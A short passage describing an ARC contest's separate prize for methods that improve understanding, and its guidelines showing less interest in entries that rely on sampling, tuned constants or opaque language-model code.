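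A good estimate is not always informative, so ARC's contest offers a prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, separate from the prizes for the best scores. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC expresses less interest in entries that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by a language model, even though such entries can win on score.
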